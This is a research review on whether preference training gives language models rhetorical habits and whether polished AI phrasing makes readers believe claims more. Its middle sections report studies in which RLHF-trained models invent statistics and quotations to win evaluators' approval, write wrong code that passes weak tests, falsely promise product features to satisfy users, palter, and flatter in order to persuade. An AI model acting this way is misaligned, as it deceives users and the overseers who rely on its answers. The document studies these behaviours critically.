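An instruction to be honest raised the odds that a response contained "rather than" by 15 percent and "not X but Y" by 34 percent, compared with an instruction to be helpful. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32 percent. Models that had to state their confidence used all three wordings less. The honesty instruction seems to have made models build up claims less and correct or limit them more.

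An effect of 15 percent can't account for a sevenfold rise, and the experiment tested models from 2023 on everyday questions. It also changed the models' instructions, not their training goal. Training a model on responses that judges rated as honest might have a larger effect or no effect.

### Does the habit appear during preference training?

If preference training creates the habit, the figure should be rare before that stage and common after it. Commercial developers don't release models from intermediate stages of training, but the makers of Tülu 3, an open model, released theirs. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions of its 8-billion-parameter model write papers from the same titles and abstracts that the Claude models were given.

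| Version of Tülu 3 8B | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, 2019 titles | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, 2026 titles |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| After preference training | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Final, after training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The figure was no more common in the final model than in the earliest version, which counts against the chain, at least for this model. But the papers were short, and the three versions used it only 23, 21 and 26 times in their first drafts. A sample that small would still have revealed a sevenfold rise, but could easily have missed a rise of a fifth.

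The preferences in Tülu's own training data make the result less surprising. In that data, "rather than" raised a response's odds of being chosen by only 9 percent, and "X, not Y" lowered them, so Tülu 3 had little to amplify. The result shows that preference training doesn't automatically produce the habit, but commercial models may have learned from raters with stronger preferences.

A broader comparison does point to the later stages of training. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked them to write the next 500 words in the same style. They then compared the models' text with what the human author had written next, measuring 66 features of grammar and style, such as hedging phrases and the passive voice.

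The two base versions of Llama 3, which had learned only to continue text, used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests, differed much more from people, as did GPT-4o and its smaller version. GPT-4o used clauses with a present participle 5.3 times as often as people, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. It also used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23 percent of its texts. Larger models did not write more like people than smaller ones did.

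The base versions of the models lack this style, so Reinhart and colleagues attribute it to instruction tuning rather than to the text the models first learned from. They can't say which part of instruction tuning is responsible. A model can pick up a mannerism from the example answers used early in that process, before any rater compares two responses. The style they found is also dense and heavy with nouns, almost the opposite of an aphorism.

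*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared two generations of models on news writing and found that the newer, instruction-tuned models vary their grammar and vocabulary less than the older ones, which lack that tuning. The two generations also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning either. But it suggests that the pattern in Llama 3 isn't limited to one company's models.

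The timing is also a problem for a simple version of the chain, because preference training was already standard before GPT-4o, and GPT-4o did not overuse "rather than" in NLP papers. If preferences are responsible for the overuse in later models, then the raters, their instructions or the strength of the training must have changed after GPT-4o.

### What readers make of the figure

Readers don't necessarily like what raters reward. Two experienced NLP researchers who co-wrote the "rather than" study read 1,000 uses of the phrase in context, without knowing where each came from, and marked each as annoying or legitimate. One found 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses and 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses annoying, while the other found none of the 2019 uses and 8.3 percent of the 2026 uses annoying.

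They rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both. But a few irritating sentences can still affect most papers. If each use has the same chance p of annoying a reader, a paper with k uses has this chance of containing at least one annoying use:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The median 2026 paper uses the phrase six times. If each use has an 11.5 percent chance of annoying the first reader, the chance that at least one of the six does is 52 percent. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51 percent of all the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the first reader and 42 percent contain one that would annoy the second, compared with about 1 percent or less of the 2019 papers.

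This may explain how preference training could reward a figure of speech that readers dislike. A rater usually judges one short response, in which a single contrast may seem thoughtful, and doesn't read eight of them in a row. In a further set of uses, taken from a mix of real papers and papers written by GPT models, disavowals were especially annoying. The first reader was annoyed by 52 percent of the disavowals and 9 percent of the other uses, and the second by 21 and 5 percent. The reward models tended to give higher scores for the clauses that annoyed the first reader, but not for those that annoyed the second.

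Both readers had expected the newer uses to annoy them more, and although they didn't know the source of a sentence, its subject may sometimes have revealed its age. Whether a sentence annoys or pleases readers also doesn't establish whether they believe it. The study therefore shows that the figure has spread and that some readers dislike it, but it can't show whether the figure makes claims seem more credible than they should.

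### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closest to testing whether preference training inflates trust. They had people judge answers that a model gave before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

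People approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

| Task | Source of reward in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story | Model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
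| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently, and these changes seem to have mattered more than better phrasing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became harder to read but still passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues did not compare different wordings of the same argument, so we can't tell from their results whether phrasing had an effect.

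The experiment is also seriously disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models were not given the stories, so they could score whether an argument sounded good but not whether it was right. The language model was given only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from that text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in this form, the model learned to pick the same option, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

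They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas before it had fallen as the reward rose. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

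Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they dispute whether the original experiment shows this happening under realistic conditions. On their account, the model in that experiment couldn't find the right answer and was rewarded by a judge that couldn't check it. Some questions people ask chatbots are similar, because neither the rater nor the model has the relevant facts, though a developer wouldn't normally set up a reading test this way.

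*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied that situation directly. It used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. In the main experiment, a model acted as a shop assistant for a user who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the model had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that the product lacked it, or no information either way.

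When the model had no information about whether the product had the feature, it claimed that the feature was there in 20.9 percent of cases before RLHF and 84.5 percent afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. Over the same training, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their training rewarded users' satisfaction before users could discover that the product was wrong, so the result doesn't show what happens when raters have time to check.

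Most of this concerns false content, but Liang and colleagues also measured empty rhetoric, which they define as flowery language that adds no substance. It increased by 39.8 percent in the shopping task, 9.4 percent in a wider set of advice scenarios and 6.1 percent on political questions. In their example, GPT-4o-mini describes a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure", a tricolon that gives almost no information about the car. This is the most direct evidence that preference training can increase impressive phrasing, although empty rhetoric also includes flowery language without any figure of speech.

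Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the benefit that users got from their purchases. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training. It may have added little to claims that were already persuasive, or shoppers may have ignored it. Paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, did the most harm after training. It reduced users' benefit by 0.49 points before RLHF and by 0.89 points afterwards.

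An automated judge, o3-mini, decided which responses contained empty rhetoric. It matched the majority view of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the category, but the raters agreed very little with one another, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering increased its rhetoric by 20.9 percent without any new training, so a rise in rhetoric from one version of a chatbot to the next need not come from preference training.

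### How automated judges rate empty sentences

As automated judges replace people in training, their biases about phrasing matter too. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave models the kind of random but grammatical statements that Pennycook and colleagues had shown to students, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated their profundity at 3.70 on average, while people rated it at 2.56. New statements made in the same way received similar ratings, so the models were probably not just recalling the published ones.

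GPT-4 rated the random statements higher than people did, but it overrated mundane statements and motivational sayings by about as much. Its ratings may just have been high in general, rather than a sign that it mistook impressive wording for depth. Some of the smaller models, including Llama-2, overrated the random statements more than the other kinds, which is better evidence of a specific weakness. Tk-Instruct rated everything lower than people did.

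Giving GPT-4 one or three examples of how to rate statements lowered its ratings of empty statements to the human level and left its other ratings about the same. Instructions to reason step by step did not have this effect. How much a model used as a judge overrates grand sentences can therefore depend on how a developer prompts it, as well as on its training.

Llama-2 also gave higher profundity ratings after RLHF than before it. If the judges used in training behave the same way, a model trained on preferences could reward the same style in its successors. But Herrera-Berg and colleagues compared only one pair of models, and those are now several generations old. Profundity ratings may also be a poor guide to which response a judge would choose. In the four preference datasets, the automated judges were less favourable to the phrase "rather than" than people were, so replacing human raters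 with models might not make this figure of speech more common.

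## Do people believe AI answers more when they are well written?

A direct test would measure how phrasing affects readers' belief in a language model's own claims, some true and some false. Such an experiment may exist, but it is not yet well known. Existing studies tend to change an AI text's length, facts or confidence along with its wording, or ask readers about something other than belief. Their usefulness as evidence about phrasing depends mainly on how closely the compared texts match in content.

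### The same posts, with and without polish

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) kept the content more constant than most studies do. They took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, when few people could have used a chatbot to help write them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from Google, rewrite them. The models received four instructions, ranging from a bare "Refine this post" to a request to tailor the post to LinkedIn and add one new idea.

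Each of 214 LinkedIn users then read one original post and three rewritten ones. The posts were unlabeled, and no one read two versions of the same post. The users rated each post from 1 to 5 on whether the author knew the topic, had thought about readers and seemed honest, and on whether the post seemed trustworthy.

Rewriting made almost no difference, with the rewritten posts scoring 0.016 points higher on average (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.13). Even the top of that interval is about 3 percent of the scale's range, slightly less than the effect of rhyme in the Croatian replication. Yet 79 percent of the participants said that writing style had influenced their ratings. The students in the 1999 rhyme experiment, by contrast, were influenced by rhyme but didn't think they were.

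This result doesn't show whether memorable phrasing makes writing more credible. The models made the posts 42 percent longer on average and nearly doubled the number of paragraphs, and nobody checked whether the new sentences were more memorable. Readers rated the author and the whole post, so they could trust both and still doubt a particular claim. Six posts are also too few to represent professional writing in general.

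The average combines rewrites that scored differently. Posts the models were told to add an idea to scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than posts they had only refined. The model had invented that idea and the post's author had not checked it, so readers trusted the posts more because of unverified content. The instruction to suit the post to LinkedIn, without a new idea, also raised scores, by 0.20 points. But none of the four instructions produced scores significantly different from those of the original posts.

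Two papers make similar comparisons with scientific texts, but they measure preference and perceived confidence rather than belief. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, raters tended to prefer versions that a model had improved over the human originals, especially for clarity and excitement, though they still chose the original in a substantial share of cases. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) asked people whether a human or an AI wording of the same scientific finding communicated it more confidently.

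### Longer explanations and extra arguments

Length has a clearer effect on trust than polish does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the main comparison, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The shortest, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

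People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The researchers balanced the lengths across the questions, so answers with long explanations were no more likely to be right.

They also measured discernment, which is how well a reader's ratings separate true claims from false ones. Their measure, known as AUC, is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

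AUC = P(rating of a correct answer > rating of a wrong answer)

People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.50. The statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference between the two scores, so the explanations increased people's trust without improving their judgement.

This is good evidence that AI answers can gain unearned credibility, though not because of their phrasing. A long explanation contains reasons that a nine-word answer lacks, and a reader who knows little about the subject may sensibly take those reasons as a sign that the answer is right. People also trusted answers that opened with "I am sure" more than those that opened with "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least, so some of an aphorism's appeal in an AI answer could come from sounding certain. The study's models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of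 GPT-4o, are now old, but the finding is more about readers than about models.

Extra arguments can also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated the plausibility of individual answers from 1 to 5, with the answers shown either alone or next to a supporting argument by GPT-4o.

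| Mean plausibility (1 to 5) | Right answer alone | Right answer with argument | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer with argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| General common sense | 4.35 | 3.91 | 2.41 | 2.86 |

The arguments raised ratings of the wrong answers and lowered ratings of the right ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.76 to 1.03 points in one set of questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious can make people wonder why it needs a defence. The change in the social questions fell just short of statistical significance (p = .069), and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Here too, the researchers added new content rather than rewording the same content.

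*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong but well-formed answers often passed as credible when people evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators mixed up criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Good writing could plausibly mislead a busy reader in this way, but the study can't show that fluency was the cause, because the tasks and evaluation forms changed between rounds and the evaluators had no plain versions of the same answers to compare.

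### Do facts or fine words persuade?

Research on political persuasion allows a rough comparison between style and information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK chat with one of 19 models about a political issue. The model followed one of eight randomly chosen strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the user's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. A basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

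The instruction to supply information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The correlation was 0.76, but it is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

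The number of claims does not seem to fully explain how persuasive the models were. In one part of the study, researchers used a reward model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. For open models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. The rest could have come from better-chosen facts, a friendlier tone, better phrasing or something else. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to this kind of training.

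The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Similarly, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

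The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. By the time of a later study, the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its methods. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent at human speed, its advantage over the debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

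The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have depended on delivering a lot of information quickly. A model can still write a neat phrase in 51 words, so if phrasing had given AI its advantage, some of that advantage should have survived the restriction. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more. Champion debaters are also good with words, so phrasing could matter a great deal and still produce a tie if both sides were equally good at it.

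### Confident words in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) examined the wording persuaders used. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion.

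| | With Claude | With a human persuader | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the partner towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | |
| Followed the partner towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | |
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Claude's side of a chat averaged 70 words, and people's averaged 14. By a standard readability formula, Claude's text required about eight years of schooling to understand, while people's required between three and four. The harder text was therefore more persuasive, which doesn't fit the idea that people believe whatever is easiest to read. But Claude also gave more elaborate explanations, which could easily have outweighed any effect of difficulty.

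Liu and colleagues then estimated how much of Claude's advantage came from particular features of its language. When they considered five features together, only the use of words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely" was statistically significant. It accounted for 1.4 points of the 7.9-point advantage, or about 18 percent. Hedges such as "maybe" made no clear difference.

Length had no statistically significant effect in this analysis, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. It was 4.8 points, over three times the estimate for confident words, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9.

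Liu and colleagues warn that, because they did not randomly assign the confident words, those words may only have accompanied whatever persuaded people. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, which adds to the doubt. Even a firm result would be about expressed confidence rather than phrasing.

The quiz also gives some idea of what happens as people get used to a model. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders. Their success stayed level while Claude's fell by about one point with each question, which would leave it roughly four points ahead by the tenth.

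One possible reason is that the model's style became tiresome. A newer Claude model, used as an automated judge, counted an average of 5.3 repeated grammatical and rhetorical patterns in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chats, compared with 3.1 in people's chats. If readers notice such patterns, they may recognise an attempt to persuade them and resist it.

Claude's success at persuading quiz takers fell significantly only when it argued for wrong answers. If they had been tiring of its style, its arguments for right answers should have become less persuasive too. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent sure of a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. This suggests that they were reacting to its mistakes more than to its prose.

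### Advisers that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people generally notice such mistakes. In the first three of its four experiments, American students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students were told the correct answer after each discussion.

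The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. In the third experiment, this was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was a mistake. Some students in that experiment received only a hint, a single message naming one answer as correct.

| Experiment and form of advice | Feedback? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
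|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3, hint | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3, hint | No | 19% | | 16% |

Students learned to be wary of a bad adviser when they got feedback. Without it, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the bad adviser persuaded 48 percent of the students without feedback and the good one persuaded 38 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .35).

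Some students in the second experiment estimated that the bad adviser had said incorrect things more often than the good one, but still followed it. The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues, however, became more resistant to false arguments. Unlike the students, they were paid for correct answers, and they answered twice as many questions with their partner, so motivation and practice may explain part of the difference.

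In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42 percent of students and hints persuaded 17 percent. This difference can't be credited to the wording, because a hint gave no reasons, while an adviser in conversation could explain, respond to objections and flatter. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison, between a conversation and a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversation was still 41 percent more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. So a large part of a chatbot's influence comes from the exchange, which a study of single sentences can't measure.

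Jones and colleagues also had an AI model label the strategies in thousands of the conversations. Flattery in the adviser's first message was the only strategy that predicted success after the researchers controlled for how the student had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, but an answer can appeal to readers through flattery as well as good writing.

Explanations did help some people recognise the truth. Across the four experiments, people who were 90 percent sure of their initial answer were about 17 points more likely to be persuaded by a true argument than by a false one. For people who were 50 percent sure, the difference was about one point. True hints had no such advantage over false ones, however sure people were. Readers apparently need some knowledge of a subject before an explanation can help them spot a bad answer, which fits the results of Steyvers and colleagues,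 whose participants mostly lacked expertise. People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know, where errors in a smooth explanation are hardest to spot.

### When the writing sounds like AI

Good writing could also backfire if readers recognise it as a machine's. The editor Eve Fairbanks argues that the ease of AI prose makes it "feel untrustworthy to readers", and that they are right not to trust it. *The LLM Style*, a sympathetic Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post that quotes her at length, questions whether AI writing seems odd to people who don't spend much time working with text. The two researchers who marked uses of "rather than" as annoying were also experienced readers who knew what to look for.

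Evidence from ordinary readers is mixed. In the LinkedIn study, people who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI trusted the rewritten posts less than the originals. The correlation was weak (r = −0.18), and these people may differ from others in many ways. Participants identified only 43 percent of the rewritten posts as AI-altered and 67 percent of the originals as human, and mostly assumed a human author when in doubt. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't make the posts harder to spot. Readers identified 45 percent of the posts rewritten with that instruction and 39 percent of those rewritten with the basic one.

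Readers identified 49 percent of Claude's rewrites and 37 percent of Gemma's as AI-written, yet they rated Claude's as more trustworthy by 0.18 points. This suggests that sounding like AI doesn't reduce trust by itself, although Claude's posts may have been better in some other respect that made up for any loss of trust.

Readers' ideas about AI style can also lead them to misjudge who wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts, one participant thought a human author's "unnecessarily complicated phrases" were probably written by a model. Another praised a model's abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher. Trust in the abstracts did not depend on whether readers thought a person or a model had written them.

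Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text may matter more than its style. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Readers who believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing distrusted the ones they took for AI, but those who believed all the profiles were AI-generated showed no such distrust. A later experiment that labelled both human and AI texts as AI-generated found no significant effect on how credible they seemed.

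Chatbot users already know that an AI wrote the answer, so they are more like the readers who thought everything was AI-generated. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that this knowledge needn't make people wary. Participants talked to either GPT-5 or a human adviser without being told which. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94 percent correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI. GPT-5 still persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers, and people rated it as more likeable and more reliable.

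Distrust of AI style therefore seems most likely among editors and other experienced readers, and where people expect a human author, as in a personal profile or an essay. Even in these cases, people's stated opinions of AI writing don't reliably predict how they judge it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, participants were generally negative about AI writing, but raters in the same study tended to prefer texts that a model had improved.

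## How can the effect of phrasing on belief be measured?

Researchers need to measure the text and its readers separately. Counting figures of speech shows how a model writes, but readers may disbelieve a text full of them or believe another too readily because of a single line. Researchers can measure belief only by having readers judge whether claims are true. Asking readers whether a neat sentence sways them isn't enough, because people's opinions of AI writing are a poor guide to how they judge it.

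### Counting the figures in an essay

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) measured the text of 225 argumentative essays, 75 each by experts, non-experts and language models. The experts had written for publications such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and all the human essays predated the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the model essays, on questions taken from the experts' topics. A language model then labelled ten kinds of rhetorical figure, along with wording that expresses certainty or doubt.

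| Mean per essay | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Self-corrections, such as "or rather" | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The models used nearly twice as many tricolons as the experts. Their essays also averaged more sentences, 105 compared with 93, so the models used closer to 70 percent more tricolons per sentence. The four models' overall scores in the study did not differ significantly, although some models wrote only 12 or 13 essays.

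Bakhshi found no significant difference between people and models in their use of closing aphorisms or of chiasmus, a reversal of words or ideas that includes antimetabole. Models may therefore be no more likely than professional essayists to end on a quotable line. The finding doesn't show whether they overuse such endings in everyday answers, such as instructions for bleeding a radiator, which a person would probably end without one.

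The labels are also uncertain because Bakhshi did not fully check them against human judgements. The example given in the definition of chiasmus, "We do not ask what language knows; we ask what language does", repeats its words in the same order and is really an antithesis. Antithesis has no category of its own among the ten, so the study can't show whether models overuse "rather than". Searching for fixed phrases instead of using a model also has problems, including false matches like those Zamaraeva and colleagues found for "X, not Y".

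### A formula that aphorisms can escape

Bakhshi also combined figures with expressions of doubt in a single score. The score distinguishes genuine markers of evidence, such as "probably", "according to" and "we measured", from performed hesitancy, which sounds cautious without saying what is uncertain or why. Calling a question "deeply nuanced" is one example. The score, called form-meaning divergence, is meant to be high when a text is more elaborate than its evidence justifies:

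form-meaning divergence = (figures per sentence × performed-hesitancy markers per sentence) / (genuine evidence markers per sentence + 1)

Suppose an essay of 100 sentences contains 20 figures, 10 markers of performed hesitancy and 25 genuine markers of evidence. Its score is:

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.016

That is close to the average of 0.017 for the models' essays. The experts averaged 0.009 and the non-experts 0.012.

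Suppose another essay of 100 sentences contains 60 aphorisms, no evidence and no hesitancy. Its score is (0.60 × 0) / (0 + 1) = 0, the lowest possible. Bakhshi multiplied the two quantities so that the score would rise only when elaborate writing and performed hesitancy occur together. But aphorisms usually persuade by leaving out caution. One of the paper's examples of overclaiming begins "Without question, sleep deprivation impairs attention" and continues with a tricolon. It seems to contain no performed hesitancy, so it would also score zero.

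Evidence also has little influence on the score because of the 1 added to the denominator. Deleting all 25 markers of evidence from the first essay would raise its score only from 0.016 to 0.020. The genuine markers also include "certainly" and "clearly", so a writer can lower the score by sounding more certain.

The models' higher average may have little to do with figures of speech. They used 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, twice the experts' 0.057, and this alone could explain nearly all of the difference in scores. The models were also told to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors were not. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have led the models to say everything was complicated. Researchers would learn more by reporting figures of speech, hesitancy and evidence separately than by combining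 them.

### Two wordings of the same fact

To measure belief, an experimenter needs claims that are known to be true or false but that most participants can't already judge, each in a plain version and a memorable one. The proverbs in most phrasing experiments are unsuitable because nobody can say whether "Woes unite foes" is true, so a higher rating can't be counted as a mistake. Researchers can create false claims by altering true ones. Wu and Aji similarly tested human and automated raters on answers with deliberate flaws in *Style Over Substance*.

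An invented example can use Venus and Mercury. Venus takes about 243 Earth days to rotate once and 225 to orbit the Sun. Mercury takes about 59 Earth days to rotate and 88 to orbit.

| | Plain | Memorable |
|---|---|---|
| True | Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun | Venus completes its year before it completes a turn |
| False | Mercury takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun | Mercury completes its year before it completes a turn |

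The snappier wording "On Venus, a day outlasts a year" would ruin the experiment because "day" can mean the time from one sunrise to the next, which is about 117 Earth days on Venus and 176 on Mercury. With that meaning, the true claim about Venus would become false and the false claim about Mercury would become true. A fact-checker therefore has to check both wordings of every claim.

People who will not take part in the main experiment should also check whether the two versions in each pair mean the same thing, whether one makes a stronger claim, whether both sound natural, and whether the memorable version is more memorable. The 1999 rhyme study had no check on naturalness, which is how "bad loaners" ended up in its materials. Writing two or three plain versions of each claim would also help, because one clumsy sentence could then distort the results less.

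Each participant should see one randomly chosen version of each claim, and a mix of plain and memorable claims overall. Each claim could appear in an ordinary chatbot answer, to resemble normal use, with the rest of the answer identical for everyone. Participants would say whether the claim is true, how sure they are, and whether they already knew about it. Questions about writing style should come last because they might reveal the experiment's purpose.

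Such an experiment has to be large. Suppose memorable wording raises the share of claims that people accept by three percentage points, from about half. A standard rule of thumb for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference gives:

judgements per wording ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

If each person judged 40 claims, 20 in each wording, that would take about 220 people. In practice it would take more people, because judgements by the same person, or of the same claim, tend to be similar. Testing whether the effect is three points larger for false claims than for true ones would take about four times as many judgements, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own error.

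### What readers remember a week later

Ratings taken right after reading can't show whether a memorable line becomes more credible later, as people recall it. To test this, researchers could invite participants back after a week, the interval Hassan and Barber used in their work on repetition.

At the second session, participants would first write down the claims they remembered. This would show whether they recalled the memorable versions better, and whether they kept words such as "may" or "some people" from either version. They would then rate the claims again, mixed with new ones. Everyone would see the same new, plain wording, so any remaining difference between the groups' ratings would have to come from the wording they saw the week before.

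Rating a claim once may influence how someone rates it again, because people like to be consistent. Some participants should therefore only read the claims in the first session and rate them a week later. The researchers can't correct the false claims until the second session is over, so subjects like the rotation of Mercury are better than subjects like the safe dose of a painkiller.

### Rewriting twice

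Writing hundreds of matched pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. But a model asked to change one feature of a text tends to change others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to correct for this when measuring how a text's features affect reward models' scores. The method rewrites each text twice and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. (David Reber is not the Reber who studied fluency.)

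They tested it on film reviews with a feature that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. Here are the scores that a reward model gave to one review and its rewrites:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | −7.6 |
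| First rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | −5.6 |

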